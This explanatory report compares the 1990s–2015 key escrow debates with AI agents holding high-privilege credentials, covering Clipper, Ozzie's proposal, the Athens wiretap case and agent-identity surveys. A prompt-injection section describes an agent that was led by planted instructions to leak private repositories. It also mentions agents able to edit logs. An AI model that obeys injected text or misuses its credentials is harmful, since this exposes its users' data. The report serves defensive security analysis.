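# What the key escrow debates teach about AI agents with high-privilege credentials

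## What are exceptional access and high-privilege credentials?

Exceptional access is a built-in way for a third party, usually a government, to read encrypted data outside the normal channel. A high-privilege credential is a password, key or token that lets its holder change, delete or administer many resources on a computer system, or issue further credentials. Governments have asked for exceptional access since the early 1990s, and security researchers have studied for almost as long what happens when a few keys open everything. High-privilege credentials used to belong mostly to system administrators and the fixed programs they wrote. Companies now also give them to AI agents, which are language models that use tools and choose their own steps toward a goal. The two kinds of access are similar enough to make the older studies worth rereading, though how far the similarity extends needs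 careful judgment.

### How key escrow works

Encryption turns readable data into text that nobody can read without a key. Symmetric encryption, the simplest kind, uses the same key to encrypt and decrypt. It is fast, but two people who have never met need a way to agree on the key while others may be listening. Public-key cryptography avoids this problem by using a pair of keys. The owner publishes the public key and keeps the private key secret. Anyone can encrypt with the public key, but only the private key can decrypt the result.

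Most systems combine the two. *Recitation 25* (LaCurts, 2025), a set of MIT class notes, describes the usual pattern, in which the sender encrypts the data with a symmetric key and uses the recipient's public key only to deliver the symmetric key safely. A symmetric key used for a single conversation or message is called a session key.

Key escrow means storing decryption keys, or the means to recover them, with someone other than the user. In the version LaCurts sketches, it adds one step to the usual pattern. Suppose Alice writes to Bob. Her program makes a session key, k, and sends three things:

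- the message, encrypted with k
- k, encrypted with Bob's public key
- k, encrypted with the public key of an escrow agent

Bob decrypts his copy of k and reads the message as usual. If the police intercept the traffic and have a warrant, they take the other copy of k to the escrow agent, the body that holds the escrow keys and releases what they unlock on request. (An escrow agent is an institution, not an AI agent.) The escrow agent uses its private key to recover k, and the police can then read the message.

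A thief who steals one session key can read one conversation. With Bob's private key, the thief can read whatever people have sent to Bob, and with the escrow agent's private key, any intercepted message sent under the scheme. The scope of a key or credential is everything it can reach, and a master key is one whose scope takes in many separate systems or records. The escrow agent's key is mathematically no weaker than the other two, but its scope is far larger.

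### From the Clipper chip to the demands of 2015

Police and intelligence agencies worried that encryption would end wiretapping. *Keys Under Doormats* (Abelson, Anderson and colleagues, 2015) recounts that in 1992 an FBI unit warned that within three years no more than 40% of its wiretaps would be intelligible, and perhaps none. The prediction proved wrong. To address this concern, the Clinton administration announced on 16 April 1993 a voluntary program with industry to make telephone calls more secure "while meeting the legitimate needs of law enforcement" (White House, *Statement by the Press Secretary*, 1993). The program relied on the Clipper chip, an encryption device for telephones. Each device had two unique secret numbers, which the manufacturer would hand over for safekeeping, and an agency with legal authority needed both to decode the calls.

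Other governments followed with plans to license encryption on condition that trusted companies held copies of the keys. The phrase "exceptional access" dates from this period and comes from the US National Research Council's *Cryptography's Role in Securing the Information Society* (1996), which examined escrowed encryption as a tool for providing such access. The study used the phrase to stress that the access lay outside "the intended bounds of the original transaction". Besides police access, the phrase covered users who lose the key to a file they encrypted and have to prove their identity to whoever keeps the backup. The long dispute has been about government access.

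By 2000 the US government had given up on key escrow. Abelson and colleagues attribute this partly to industry pressure during the dot-com boom and political resistance from the European Union. They also give some credit to a 1997 report that most of them had written. The United States also relaxed its export controls on encryption around 2000.

The demand came back in 2014 and 2015. James Comey, then director of the FBI, said his agency wanted "to use the front door, with clarity and transparency", rather than a back door. After the Charlie Hebdo murders in Paris, the British prime minister David Cameron said his country should not allow a means of communication that the state could not read even with a warrant signed personally by the home secretary. Most of the 1997 group reconvened and wrote *Keys Under Doormats* in reply. LaCurts credits the paper with influencing the Obama administration's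 choice not to pursue exceptional access, but the dispute continues.

### How an AI agent comes to hold credentials

A language model on its own produces text. *Towards Elastic Least Privilege for Agent Planning* (Parkinson, Wang and Mustafa, 2026) describes an agent as such a model combined with tools, credentials and an objective. The user states a task. The model proposes a step, such as searching a mailbox or running a command, and the software around it carries out that step with whatever credential the tool needs. The result goes back to the model as text, and the model picks the next step. The main difference from an ordinary script is that nobody wrote the sequence of steps in advance.

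*Authorization Architectures for Tool-Using AI Agents* (Surapani, Kakitapelli and colleagues, 2026) reports that one count of public repositories found 177,436 agent tools created between November 2024 and February 2026. The count covers only tools for the Model Context Protocol, a common standard for connecting agents to outside services.

A credential is a secret that a system accepts as proof of identity or permission. Surapani and colleagues distinguish authentication, which establishes who is asking, from authorization, which determines whether that party may take a particular action. An agent can hold a valid token and still lack its user's authority for the request it is making. Plain API keys, the long strings that programs use in place of passwords, blur this distinction because a service that relies on one will usually serve anyone who presents it.

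Agents get their credentials in several ways. A developer who starts a coding agent on a laptop typically gives it access to whatever the developer is already logged into. An agent on a company's servers may use a service account, which is an account set up for software, and several programs may share the same one. A user can also grant an agent access through a consent screen, such as "allow this app to see your calendar". The calendar service then issues a token under OAuth, the standard behind such screens.

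In the last route, the agent finds a key that somebody left in a configuration file it can read. Parkinson and colleagues distinguish authority that a user delegates from authority that an administrator issues to the agent's own identity. The key fits neither category, because nobody decided that the agent should have it. Their proposal for controlling agents does not cover undeclared credentials of this kind.

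### What the credentials allow

Permissions come in levels. GitHub, where many programmers keep their code, ranks the roles on a repository (a project's store of files) as Read, Triage, Write, Maintain and Admin. Amazon's cloud service sorts every action into List, Read, Tagging, Write or Permissions management. The top level of each scale differs in kind from the bottom one, because someone who can change permissions can give themselves or anyone else more access.

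This report refers repeatedly to three kinds of high-privilege rights. Root is the account on Unix-like machines that bypasses ordinary permission checks, so its holder can usually read any file, install any program and erase the logs. Administrator rights over a cloud account or a company directory cover many machines and let the holder create and delete servers, user accounts and other people's permissions. The right to issue tokens lets its holder create a second credential, which will keep working after the first is cancelled unless the system ties the two together.

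Even an ordinary credential can have a wide scope. Parkinson and colleagues give the example of a coding assistant that a user connects to GitHub with an older type of access token. The token lets the agent use about 40 tools, 16 of which can make changes, on every repository the user can access. To summarize the open issues in one repository, the agent needs only two read-only tools on that repository. The extra access violates least privilege, the long-standing security principle that a program should have only the access its task requires.

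The token also gives the agent standing access, meaning permission that stays valid whether or not a task needs it. It may keep working long after everyone has forgotten the agent. Pogorelec (2026), in *Forgotten AI agents may still access sensitive company data*, reports that dormant agents keep their credentials and their access to systems. The Cloud Security Alliance, an industry body, calls this buildup "retirement debt".

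### Prompt injection and the confused deputy

An outsider can use an agent's credential without stealing it. In prompt injection, the attacker hides instructions in material that an agent will read, and the agent follows them. This works because a language model receives both its instructions and the material it reads as text, and cannot reliably tell them apart. Parkinson and colleagues cite a reported case on GitHub in which someone planted a malicious instruction in a public repository. An agent read it, then read its user's private repositories and published their contents. A token that could read only the public repository would have prevented the leak.

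Security researchers described the confused deputy problem long before language models existed. Someone who lacks the authority to do something tricks a program that legitimately has it into doing it for them. Hartman's *Your AI Agent Is an Easily Confused Deputy* gives an example that doesn't involve AI. Microsoft Defender for Cloud scans customers' cloud accounts for security problems, which requires extensive privileges in all of them. In February 2024, two instructors at the SANS Institute, a security training organization, reported to Microsoft that under certain conditions the service could disclose one customer's security findings to unauthorized third parties. Microsoft rated the flaw critical and paid a bounty.

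Surapani and colleagues treat prompt injection as a form of the same thing, in which untrusted text causes an agent to use the authority of the person it works for. This seems right, and it means the attack is hard to spot in logs, because the credential and the agent presenting it are both genuine. Only the source of the instruction is wrong, and most systems that check credentials receive no information about that source.

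### How organizations authenticate their agents

The most detailed recent figures come from *Identity and Access Gaps in the Age of Autonomous AI* (Baron, 2026), a Cloud Security Alliance survey of 228 IT and security professionals in January 2026. Baron asked how an agent's identity is typically represented when it acts, and respondents could give more than one answer.

| Identity the agent acts under | Share of organizations |
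|---|---|
| An application or workload identity | 52% |
| A shared or generic service account | 43% |
| A dedicated identity of its own | 36% |
| A human user's identity | 31% |
| Unsure | 12% |

A workload identity belongs to a piece of running software, so the first row is reasonably good practice. The second and fourth rows are worrying because an agent on a borrowed account receives every permission attached to that account, including those granted years ago for another purpose. Only 32% of respondents said they could very clearly distinguish an agent's actions from a person's. When asked how often their agents' credentials change, 33% did not know and 9% said rarely or never, while 20% follow the better practice of replacing them continuously or at every use. 74% agreed that agents often receive more access than their tasks require, though most of those agreed only "somewhat".

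The sample is small, and Aembit, a company that sells access management for AI agents, paid for the survey and helped write the questions. It would be unwise to lean on any single percentage. Other surveys point the same way, however. In one that the identity company Strata paid for in September and October 2025, with 285 respondents, the Cloud Security Alliance (2026) found that 44% used or planned to use static API keys for their agents, and 43% usernames and passwords. (Strata itself reports both figures as present use, which is a stronger claim.)

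Postman, an API software company, ran the largest and newest survey, with nearly 9,000 developers, architects and executives. Pogorelec (2026), in *AI agent API security hasn't caught up with agents already running*, reports that about four in ten had not worked out at all how to handle credentials and identity for agents, and that three in ten let agents log in with the same credentials as any other program. About a third had given every agent its own identity, close to Baron's 36%. The companies that plan their APIs most carefully are more likely to keep a list of their agents, but 43.2% of them let agents share ordinary credentials, compared with 23.0% of the companies that plan least carefully. The careful companies also run many more agents.

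### Keys that read and credentials that act

Escrow keys and agents' credentials both put wide access behind a few secrets. An escrow key is meant for reading encrypted data, and its critics mainly feared that the wrong people would use it to do so. An agent may also be able to read data with its credentials, but it can use them to delete a database, send a payment or create new credentials as well.

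Access that only allows reading can be as dangerous as access that allows action. Parkinson and colleagues suggest weighting an agent's permissions at 1 for reading, 3 for writing and 9 for administering. On that scale alone, an escrow key to a whole country's messages would score very low for each item it opens. They recognize this and deal with confidentiality separately. Escrow researchers mainly studied the damage from exposure rather than from action. How much of what they found also applies to credentials that let an AI agent act, when anyone who can give the agent text may be able to steer it?

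## What did the key escrow studies find about master access?

The escrow researchers concluded that the danger of a master key came mainly from what governments wanted to do with it. Better storage and cryptography could reduce the danger, usually at considerable cost, but could not remove it. Abelson, Anderson and colleagues made this argument most fully in *The Risks Of "Key Recovery," "Key Escrow," And "Trusted Third-Party" Encryption* (1998), the second edition of their 1997 report, with replies to critics added. They used "key recovery" for the whole family of schemes, including key escrow.

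### Three requirements and a permanent secret

Abelson and colleagues started from what governments had asked for rather than the details of particular proposals. Police wanted to recover data without its owner's knowledge. They wanted every encryption product to allow this, because key recovery would help them only if it covered most encrypted data. They also wanted the data quickly, and US regulations required a recovery agent to answer a request within two hours, day or night.

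A business that wants to recover its own files needs none of this. Its staff usually know the rules for access, and auditors can check who has used that access. It has no reason to keep the key to an encrypted phone call, because if the key fails, the callers notice at once and set up a new one. It can keep its spare keys in a safe deposit box, since it can wait until the bank opens to retrieve them.

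An escrow agent who must give police access to data within two hours can't keep the key in a safe deposit box. The agent has to store the key for years in case police request the data, and keep it close enough to a network to use at short notice. But a valuable key is safest when it is hard to reach. Abelson and colleagues argued that this conflict arises under any design, whether the agent holds private keys or session keys, keeps them whole or in pieces, or works alone or with thousands of other agents.

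This is the most persuasive part of their case because it doesn't depend on any one designer's mistakes. It also means the conclusion weakens when a government drops one of the requirements, as some later proposals tried to do.

### What follows from keeping the secret

Without key recovery, people can protect their data by protecting their own keys, but key recovery makes them also depend on a recovery agent they did not hire and cannot watch. Abelson and colleagues call the owner's vigilance the first line of defense against misuse. Covert access removes that defense because the owner, who is the person most likely to object, never finds out if somebody recovers a key by mistake or by fraud.

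A recovery agent's own staff might misuse their access for money, out of ideology or under blackmail. A government might also misuse it as a matter of policy, for example by reading foreign companies' messages to help its own companies. The authors gave no figures for how often this would happen, but they pointed out that people in sensitive positions had often betrayed their employers, and saw no reason to expect better of recovery agents.

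Outsiders would also have more reason to attack. Breaking into one person's computer to steal one key may not be worth the trouble, but a database of everyone's keys would justify a great deal of effort. Abelson and colleagues compare a recovery agent with a certification authority, an organization that vouches that a public key belongs to a particular person. A thief who steals the authority's secret key can forge certificates, but one who steals a recovery agent's secrets may be able to read every customer's data. Each encrypted message would also have to carry a pointer to wherever its key could be recovered, so attackers would know where to look.

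Key recovery also prevents forward secrecy, the practice of destroying temporary keys after use so that a later theft does not expose earlier communications. Two telephones can agree on a key at the start of a call and erase it at the end. After that, nobody can decrypt a recording of the call, not even the callers. A recovery system has to keep some means of decrypting the call in case the police want it next year, and someone can steal whatever the system keeps.

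The last problem was scale. More than 17,000 local, state and federal law enforcement agencies in the United States might ask for keys, and other countries had their own. There were already over 800 encryption products. Abelson and colleagues expected about 100 million internet users by 2000 and hundreds of billions of session keys. For every request, a recovery center would have to:

- identify the officer and check the court order
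- match the order to the right person, data and dates
- recover the key and send it securely to the right place
- keep a reliable record of what it had done

It would have two hours for all of this, and little time to investigate if something looked wrong. The authors doubted that anyone could run such a service securely even with a full day for each request. They thought centers would inevitably release the wrong key or obey a fraudulent request at times.

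### How a stolen signature could open the whole system

A fraudulent request could turn one small theft into a larger one. In a company, the supervisor who keeps the spare keys knows the people who ask for them. If a telephone request sounds odd, the supervisor can ask about something only the real colleague would remember. A national recovery center can't do this for officers from 17,000 agencies. Criminals can forge paper documents, so the center would have to rely on digital signatures, which an officer makes with a private signature key.

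Suppose a thief steals one officer's signature key. The thief can now sign requests that the center has every reason to accept, and each request produces another key. If one of those keys protects the center's own messages to the police, the thief can intercept other keys as the center sends them. Abelson and colleagues describe this as using the recovery system to attack itself. The thief only has to impersonate someone the center obeys, without breaking into the center or learning its master key.

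Some recovery schemes would have made matters worse by storing signature keys as well, although the police had no need of them for wiretapping.

### Granularity and scope

Abelson and colleagues compare designs by their granularity and scope. Granularity is the kind of key that a recovery agent can recover, whether for a user, a device or a single session. Scope is how much damage would result if someone compromised the agent's own key.

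Coarse granularity is convenient because the police only have to ask once for a suspect's master key. But they can then read everything the suspect sends or receives, including messages the warrant may not cover. With fine granularity, the escrow agent can release the key to one file, or to the calls made in a certain week, but the police have to make more requests and the system needs a more complicated design.

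Fine granularity does little to reduce scope. In a scheme like the one Alice and Bob used, a police officer with a warrant for one call gets one session key, but the agent's private key can still recover every session key. The authors call that private key a global single point of failure. The agent also has to use it for every recovery, and each use could expose it.

A recovery agent could have many keys, perhaps one for each user, but it would then have to create them and distribute them safely. It could split each key with a second agent, but this would at least double the running costs. The two agents would still have to reassemble the key quickly for the police, and the assembled key could itself be stolen. Abelson and colleagues found that the designs that are easiest to understand and check tend to fail the most badly. For this reason, they thought the scheme with a single recovery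 key was among the worst possible, and they reported that several commercial products used almost exactly that scheme.

### How Matt Blaze defeated the Clipper chip

The Clipper chip, which the National Security Agency (NSA) designed and the US government announced in 1993, gave the researchers a real example of how hard these systems were to build. In *Protocol Failure in the Escrowed Encryption Standard*, Blaze (1994) showed that people could use the chip's encryption and still stop the police from decrypting their communications.

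A Clipper chip began each encrypted conversation by sending a 128-bit block called the Law Enforcement Access Field. The field had three parts.

| Part of the field | Length | Purpose |
|---|---|---|
| The sending chip's serial number | 32 bits | Told the police which chip's key to request |
| The session key, encrypted with that chip's own "unit key" | 80 bits | Let the police decrypt the conversation |
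| A checksum | 16 bits | Let the receiving chip test whether the field was valid |

The chip then encrypted the whole field with a "family key" that all compatible chips shared. To listen to a call, the police would decrypt the field with the family key and read the serial number. They would take the number to two federal agencies, each of which held half of that chip's unit key. Combining the halves would give them the unit key, which decrypted the session key, which in turn decrypted the call.

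People could have defeated the scheme easily by leaving the field out, so the designers made the receiving chip decrypt nothing until it had a valid field. But the validity check was flawed, because the chip did not have the sender's unit key and so could not decrypt the session key in the field to confirm it was the right one. It could only recompute the checksum, which depended partly on the session key that both chips already shared, and check whether the result matched.

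A 16-bit checksum has 2^16, or 65,536, possible values. If a user offers a chip 128 random bits as an access field, the chip decrypts them with the family key and gets bits that are just as random. The checksum therefore has a 1 in 65,536 chance of being correct, so the user would need an average of 65,536 attempts to succeed.

The user doesn't need the family key, because their own chip can run the same test on each guess. Once a guess passes, the user sends it to the other person's chip, which also accepts it. Police who intercept the call find a correct checksum, but the serial number and session key are meaningless.

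Blaze timed the attack on a prototype computer card that the NSA had lent him. Each guess took about 38 milliseconds, so a search would take about 42 minutes on average, or under 45 seconds with 60 cards in parallel. The 42-minute delay is too long at the start of a telephone call, but tolerable for an email or a stored file. Two people who both wanted to evade the police could skip the search, because the receiver's chip could generate a valid field of its own and the receiver could feed it back to the same chip.

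The repairs all had drawbacks. A 64-bit checksum would have stopped the guessing, but the longer field would have meant redesigning the chips and the products around them. A slower test would have annoyed honest callers. A limit on wrong guesses would have let anyone who could add noise to the line disable someone else's chip.

NIST (1994), the US standards agency, replied that the government had met its basic objective of secure communication that still allowed lawful wiretaps. That was a reasonable answer for telephone calls, since Blaze himself thought the search was too slow for them. It was a weaker answer for email and files, where the attack worked.

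Blaze's attack on the Clipper chip exposed nobody's messages. If anything, it made users safer by shutting out one possible eavesdropper. The flaw therefore doesn't prove that criminals could have used the government's back door, but it does support the claim about complexity. The chip had to enforce the interests of a third party outside the conversation against two people who controlled the equipment, and one of the world's most capable cryptographic agencies got this wrong.

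In *Key Escrow from a Safe Distance*, Blaze (2011) wrote that a better checksum would not have saved Clipper. The government would still have had to protect a growing database of keys. Clipper also required special hardware when software could encrypt for almost nothing. Only AT&T ever produced a full product based on it, and the device cost more than $1,000.

### What *Keys Under Doormats* added in 2015

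Forward secrecy had spread widely by 2015, when most of the same researchers returned to the subject in *Keys Under Doormats*. Key escrow would have hindered a good practice in 1998, but now it would have forced companies to abandon one they were rapidly adopting. Abelson and colleagues used a break-in to explain the harm. With forward secrecy, an intruder who steals a company's keys can read messages from the day of the theft until the company notices and repairs the damage. With escrow, the theft of one key also exposes every earlier message that relied on it, so a system that lets the police read a year of past data would let a thief read the same data.

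The second addition concerned authenticated encryption, which was becoming standard. It uses one temporary key both to hide a message and to prove that nobody has altered it. If an escrow agent released that key so that police could read messages, anyone who received it could also forge them. Engineers could avoid this by going back to separate keys for the two jobs, but that would double the computing work and create more opportunities for error.

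*Keys Under Doormats* (2015) explains more plainly why speed was so damaging. Security engineers normally keep their most valuable keys offline, or split them among several people so that no one can use them alone. Both methods work by making the key slow and inconvenient to use, since someone has to fetch an offline key and several people have to agree to use a split one. Neither is practical when thousands of police agencies need rapid access, so the most dangerous keys would lack the usual protection.

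Part of the studies' evidence came from breaches of other kinds of systems. Intruders had recently stolen personnel records from the US Office of Personnel Management, and many federal agencies lost data at once because they all depended on that one insecure office. The office held no escrow keys, so the breach supports the general point about concentration but provides little evidence about escrow itself. Intruders had also broken into telephone networks with built-in wiretap access, which are more comparable to escrow systems.

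Website encryption provides a less obvious example. In the 1990s the US government allowed companies to export only weakened encryption. Website operators kept supporting the old methods for customers with old software, and researchers were still finding serious vulnerabilities in them around 2015, some fifteen years after the policy ended. This is good evidence that deliberate weaknesses can outlive the reason for them, though it involved weak ciphers, not stolen master keys.

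Abelson and colleagues thought the greatest obstacle might be jurisdiction. If the United States and Britain could demand access, China could as well, and a British developer whose app had Chinese users would have to decide whether to comply. An access mechanism would work equally well for a government that respects the law and one that does not. The 1998 report had mentioned international abuse briefly. By 2015, people all over the world were using the same few apps, which made the question much harder to avoid.

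### The early critics and Ray Ozzie's proposal

Abelson and colleagues said their 1997 report drew little detailed criticism. In 1998 they responded to three objections. Some critics said the report had assumed one huge central system. The authors replied that the risks came from what the system had to do, however many organizations shared the work. Others pointed out that companies were already building key recovery products. The authors answered that these products served narrow purposes and that nothing suggested they would work for everybody. Still others said the benefits outweighed the costs. The authors declined to argue this point, saying it was a matter for policymakers and the market.

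Ray Ozzie, a former chief software architect at Microsoft, posed a more serious challenge. He thought cryptographers had given up too easily, and in 2016 he began showing technology companies and officials a proposal called Clear, which applied only to locked devices. Each phone would store its own unlocking code, encrypted with the manufacturer's public key. Police who had a warrant and the phone would copy the encrypted code and send it to the manufacturer, whose staff would decrypt it in a vault and send it back. The phone would then unlock and permanently disable itself, so that its owner would be sure to notice.

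Clear therefore gave up covert access, and a stolen master key would be useless without the phone itself. Ozzie mainly argued that manufacturers already guard something just as dangerous, the signing keys that certify their software updates. A thief with such a key could send malicious software to a vast number of phones. He reasoned that if Apple can protect its signing key, it can protect one more key in the same way. Butler Lampson, a Turing Award winner, found the approach completely reasonable.

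Bellovin, Blaze and colleagues (2018), in *Ray Ozzie's crypto proposal*, replied that a manufacturer would use the access key very differently from its update-signing key. It signs updates rarely and on a schedule, so it can take elaborate precautions each time. It would need the access key thousands of times a year, at the request of some 15,000 US police agencies. They also argued that the access key would be more valuable to most attackers, since it opens a chosen phone immediately.

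The point about frequency is stronger. A stolen signing key can also do enormous harm, and unlike the access key, it works on phones the thief has never touched. But it's hard to see how a company could treat thousands of requests a year with the care it gives to a handful of updates. Ozzie answered that large technology firms already manage keys at scale, for example to verify thousands of app developers. That shows they can run a busy system, but not that they can run one in which a single mistake unlocks a stranger's phone.

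Eran Tromer, a cryptographer, found a different weakness when Ozzie presented Clear at Columbia University in January 2018. In his attack, criminals steal an executive's phone and copy its encrypted code onto a specially prepared phone. They arrange for the police to seize the prepared phone in an investigation. The police get a warrant and send the code to the manufacturer, who decrypts it. When the police enter the result, the prepared phone sends it to the criminals, who use it to unlock the executive's phone.

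In this attack, the police and the manufacturer are confused deputies who follow the procedure correctly but end up helping the criminals, without anyone stealing the master key. Ozzie acknowledged the flaw and said he could fix it.

### GCHQ's six principles

Levy and Robinson (2018) wrote *Principles for a More Informed Exceptional Access Debate* as technical directors at GCHQ, the British signals intelligence agency. They took a different approach from the escrow researchers but agreed with them on much. They called a global escrow system under government control "a catastrophically dumb solution". Their six principles accepted that the police could not expect access in every case. They wanted a person at the service provider to take part in every request, to limit how often governments could use the power, and they wanted outside experts to review the design.

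Levy and Robinson retreated from the three requirements of 1998. They gave up universal access, and a person in the loop would make access slower, but they still required it to be covert. They suggested that a messaging company could silently add a police officer to a suspect's conversation. The company already decides which devices belong to which user, so it could add one more and suppress the notification. Every message would stay encrypted, but one recipient would be hidden. They compared this to the crocodile clips that police once attached to telephone lines.

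Landau (2018), in *Exceptional Access*, praised the principles but argued that the suggestion broke them. One principle was that access should not change the trust between a company and its users, yet the company would have to mislead users about who was listening. The company would also have to make its method for agreeing on keys more complicated, and so more prone to errors. A coalition of civil society groups, researchers and companies made similar points in its *Open Letter to GCHQ* (2019). The coalition supported all six principles but argued that deceiving one suspect would require the company to rewrite the app for everybody, so any mistake in the new code would affect every user. It also argued that other governments would demand the same feature.

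Their objections are sound, but they differ from the 1998 argument because the British suggestion involves no store of escrowed keys to steal. The danger is that whoever can change the list of participants without anyone noticing can join any conversation, which amounts to master access.

### Two attempts at common ground

For the National Academies' *Decrypting the Encryption Debate* (2018), a committee heard three technical proposals for exceptional access, including Ozzie's, but did not rule on any of them. Instead, it drew up questions for policymakers to ask about how well a proposal would work for the police and how it would affect security, civil liberties, commerce, cost, existing law and other countries. *No middle ground* (2018), a European Council on Foreign Relations paper opposing exceptional access, criticized the committee for concentrating overwhelmingly on how governments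 could get access.

In *Analysis of the CLEAR Protocol per the National Academies' Framework*, Bellovin, Blaze and colleagues (2018) then applied the committee's questions to Ozzie's scheme, Clear. They could not answer most of them because Clear was "a sketch of an idea". They considered a safe version possible but not plausible. A supporter of access could fairly reply that nobody will pay to develop a full design while experts dismiss every outline. Still, many of the risks lie in details Ozzie left open, such as how a manufacturer would check a request from a foreign police force.

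The Carnegie Endowment's *Moving the Encryption Policy Conversation Forward* (2019) came from a working group with a wide range of views. It concluded that no single approach could suit every technology, and singled out data stored on mobile phones as the most promising subject for discussion. In *More on Law Enforcement Backdoor Demands*, Schneier saw its main contribution as the principle that a back door into phones should not also open communications. That distinction is useful because access to files on a seized phone is much narrower than access to live messages across a network. The security news site Duo reported that the group had been unable to come up with a design, and a member said that it had not reached consensus.

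### What the escrow researchers did not claim

Abelson and colleagues accepted in 1998 that a business might sensibly keep copies of the keys to its stored data. Only a few people there can recover a key, they often work in the same place and know each other, and the owner of the data usually knows about it. In 2015 Abelson and colleagues noted that many companies already held the keys to their employees' encrypted laptops, so investigators who want to read a bank trader's laptop can serve an order on the bank. The researchers thought this worked "tolerably well" within one company or one well-regulated industry, but they objected to doing it secretly, in a hurry and for the whole world.

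The 1998 authors also had no breach rates to report, because nobody had ever run a key recovery system on the scale that governments wanted. They relied on their experience of building and breaking encryption systems, and on the flaws that researchers had already found in most of the proposals. Their claim that errors were inevitable was an expert prediction, and a government weighing risks against benefits couldn't use it to work out whether a recovery center would suffer a serious breach every year or every thirty years.

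They also did not try to estimate the benefits, and said it was up to the supporters of key recovery to show that the benefits outweighed the risks.

A small group wrote much of this literature. Bellovin, Blaze and Rivest signed the 1998 report, *Keys Under Doormats* and both replies to Ozzie, and Landau signed all but the 1998 report. Their agreement across twenty years is therefore weaker evidence than the same number of papers from separate groups would be. The partial agreement of GCHQ's experts is stronger evidence, because they had strong reasons to want a different answer.

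### Where governments stood in 2025 and 2026

Governments have mostly stopped asking for a central store of keys and now tend to order companies to find their own way of providing access. In January 2025 the British government secretly ordered Apple to provide access to backups protected by Advanced Data Protection, an option that prevents Apple itself from reading them. The order reportedly covered users worldwide. Apple withdrew the option from British customers in February and challenged the order. In August the US director of national intelligence, Tulsi Gabbard, announced that Britain had agreed to drop the demand, but by October the press was reporting a new order limited to British users.

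France considered a plan close to the GCHQ suggestion, which would have made messaging services let investigators join encrypted conversations unseen. The National Assembly voted it down in March 2025. That same year, the European Commission announced that it would prepare a technology roadmap on encryption in 2026, to look for ways to give police lawful access without weakening security.

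## What happened to communication networks built with wiretap access?

The escrow researchers' 1998 predictions were never tested directly. Telephone wiretapping is the nearest substitute. In 1994, a year after the Clipper announcement, the US Congress passed the Communications Assistance for Law Enforcement Act (CALEA). It requires telephone companies to design their networks so that police with a court order can tap them. Other countries adopted similar rules, and manufacturers built tapping functions into their equipment.

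Like key recovery, networks built with wiretap access give a third party covert access to anybody's calls through one mechanism, although they hold no escrowed keys. A company's staff are supposed to operate that mechanism only with court approval.

### How a telephone exchange taps a call

The best public account of such a system comes from a case in which it failed. Prevelakis and Spinellis, in *The Athens Affair*, worked from hundreds of pages of testimony to a Greek parliamentary committee. They explain that Vodafone Greece, the country's largest mobile operator, connected its calls with large computers called switches, which it bought from the Swedish manufacturer Ericsson. Ericsson divided wiretapping between two pieces of software:

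- The interception function runs inside the switch. It copies a call as it passes through and sends the copy to a police telephone line.
- The management program runs on the staff's side. When a court order arrives, an employee enters the number in a form, and the program records the request and tells the switch to start the tap.

The management program lists the taps that somebody has requested, and the switch lists the taps that are running. An auditor can compare the two lists. If staff have entered twelve numbers and the switch is tapping thirteen, one tap probably has no court order behind it. The check takes little effort, and the auditor doesn't need a theory about who might attack the system or how.

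### The tapping of about 100 phones in Athens

Ericsson sold the management program as an optional extra, and Vodafone had not bought it. In early 2003, Vodafone upgraded its switches to a software version that included the interception function. Ericsson mentioned this in a letter that came with the upgrade. The switches could then tap calls, but Vodafone had no proper way to request a tap or keep a record of one.

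In August 2004, a few days before the Athens Olympics opened, unknown intruders installed their own software on three of the switches. The software started the interception function directly, without the management program. Whenever a targeted phone made or received a call, the switch sent a copy to one of 14 mobile phones that the intruders had registered that summer.

The intruders tapped about 100 people. The targets included the prime minister, Costas Karamanlis, and his wife, the ministers of defense, foreign affairs and justice, the mayor of Athens, peace activists, and an employee of the US embassy. Investigators never found any recordings, so nobody knows how many of the calls the intruders listened to.

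Mobile phones encrypted calls only as far as the base station, so the calls crossed the company's core network unencrypted. That is why the intruders, like lawful wiretaps, intercepted calls in the core network. Prevelakis and Spinellis note that end-to-end encryption would have made legal wiretaps very difficult.

### Why the audit could not work

Vodafone bore the risk of wiretap access without the record-keeping that was supposed to come with it. The company had no list of requested taps to compare with the active ones, and it presumably had no routine for checking a function it didn't use.

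Vodafone might not have caught the intruders even if it had bought the management program. The switch reports its own active taps, and the intruders had changed its software and kept their taps off its official list. An auditor who compared that list with the management program's might have found that they matched. Prevelakis and Spinellis recommend a separate monitoring computer so that rogue software on the switch cannot alter the evidence. The same weakness affects any log that an intruder, or an AI agent, has permission to edit.

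Even so, the case adds to the 1998 argument. Abelson and colleagues had worried about a busy recovery service with staff, deadlines and thousands of requests. Athens had no such service, yet the intruders were able to exploit the wiretap function while it sat unused. If Ericsson had left the function out until a customer bought the controls for it, the intruders would have had to write their own. They were skilled enough that this might only have slowed them down, but Vodafone would have lost nothing by not having the function.

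### How a fault exposed the taps

On 24 January 2005 the intruders updated their software, and the update caused text messages from another operator to go undelivered. The switch automatically reported the failures, and Vodafone asked Ericsson to look into what seemed like a harmless fault. Ericsson examined the snapshots that the switch regularly saved of its programs and data, and found a list of the tapped numbers and then the software itself.

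Ericsson told Vodafone about the software on 4 March, nearly seven months after the tapping began. The head of Vodafone Greece ordered technicians to remove it, and on 10 March he informed the prime minister's office. Removing it so quickly almost certainly warned the intruders, who could then switch off their phones before anyone traced them. Costas Tsalikidis, Vodafone Greece's head of network planning, had died on 9 March in an apparent suicide. Nobody has established a connection between his death and the taps.

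The investigators then discovered how little evidence remained.

| Record | What happened to it |
|---|---|
| The switches' logs of commands | Vodafone kept them for only five days, because billing data needed the storage space |
| Logs of who had connected to the switches' management system | An upgrade in July 2005 erased them on two of three servers, and Vodafone had kept no backups |
| Visitors' sign-in books | Vodafone destroyed the relevant ones when the usual six months had passed |

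The visitors' books could have mattered a great deal because, according to a state report, the last person to access the switch before the text messages failed carried a visitor's badge. In December 2006 the Greek communications privacy authority fined Vodafone €76 million. When Prevelakis and Spinellis published their account in July 2007, nobody had identified the culprits or established whether they had help from inside the company.

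Vodafone had the information to catch the intruders much earlier. The phones that received the copied calls were active whenever the targets' phones were, and a statistical analysis of the call records might have revealed the pattern. Telephone companies already ran this kind of analysis for marketing.

### Salt Typhoon and the American wiretap systems

In October 2024 the *Wall Street Journal* reported that hackers had broken into American telephone companies. US officials attribute the intrusions to a group working for the Chinese state, known as Salt Typhoon. China denies responsibility (Tucker, 2024, *Chinese hacking campaign hit a 9th U.S. telecom firm, White House says*).

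In a joint statement, the FBI and CISA, the US government's cybersecurity agency, said that the intruders had taken:

- customers' call records
- private communications of a limited number of people, most of them involved in government or politics
- certain information that US law enforcement had requested under court orders

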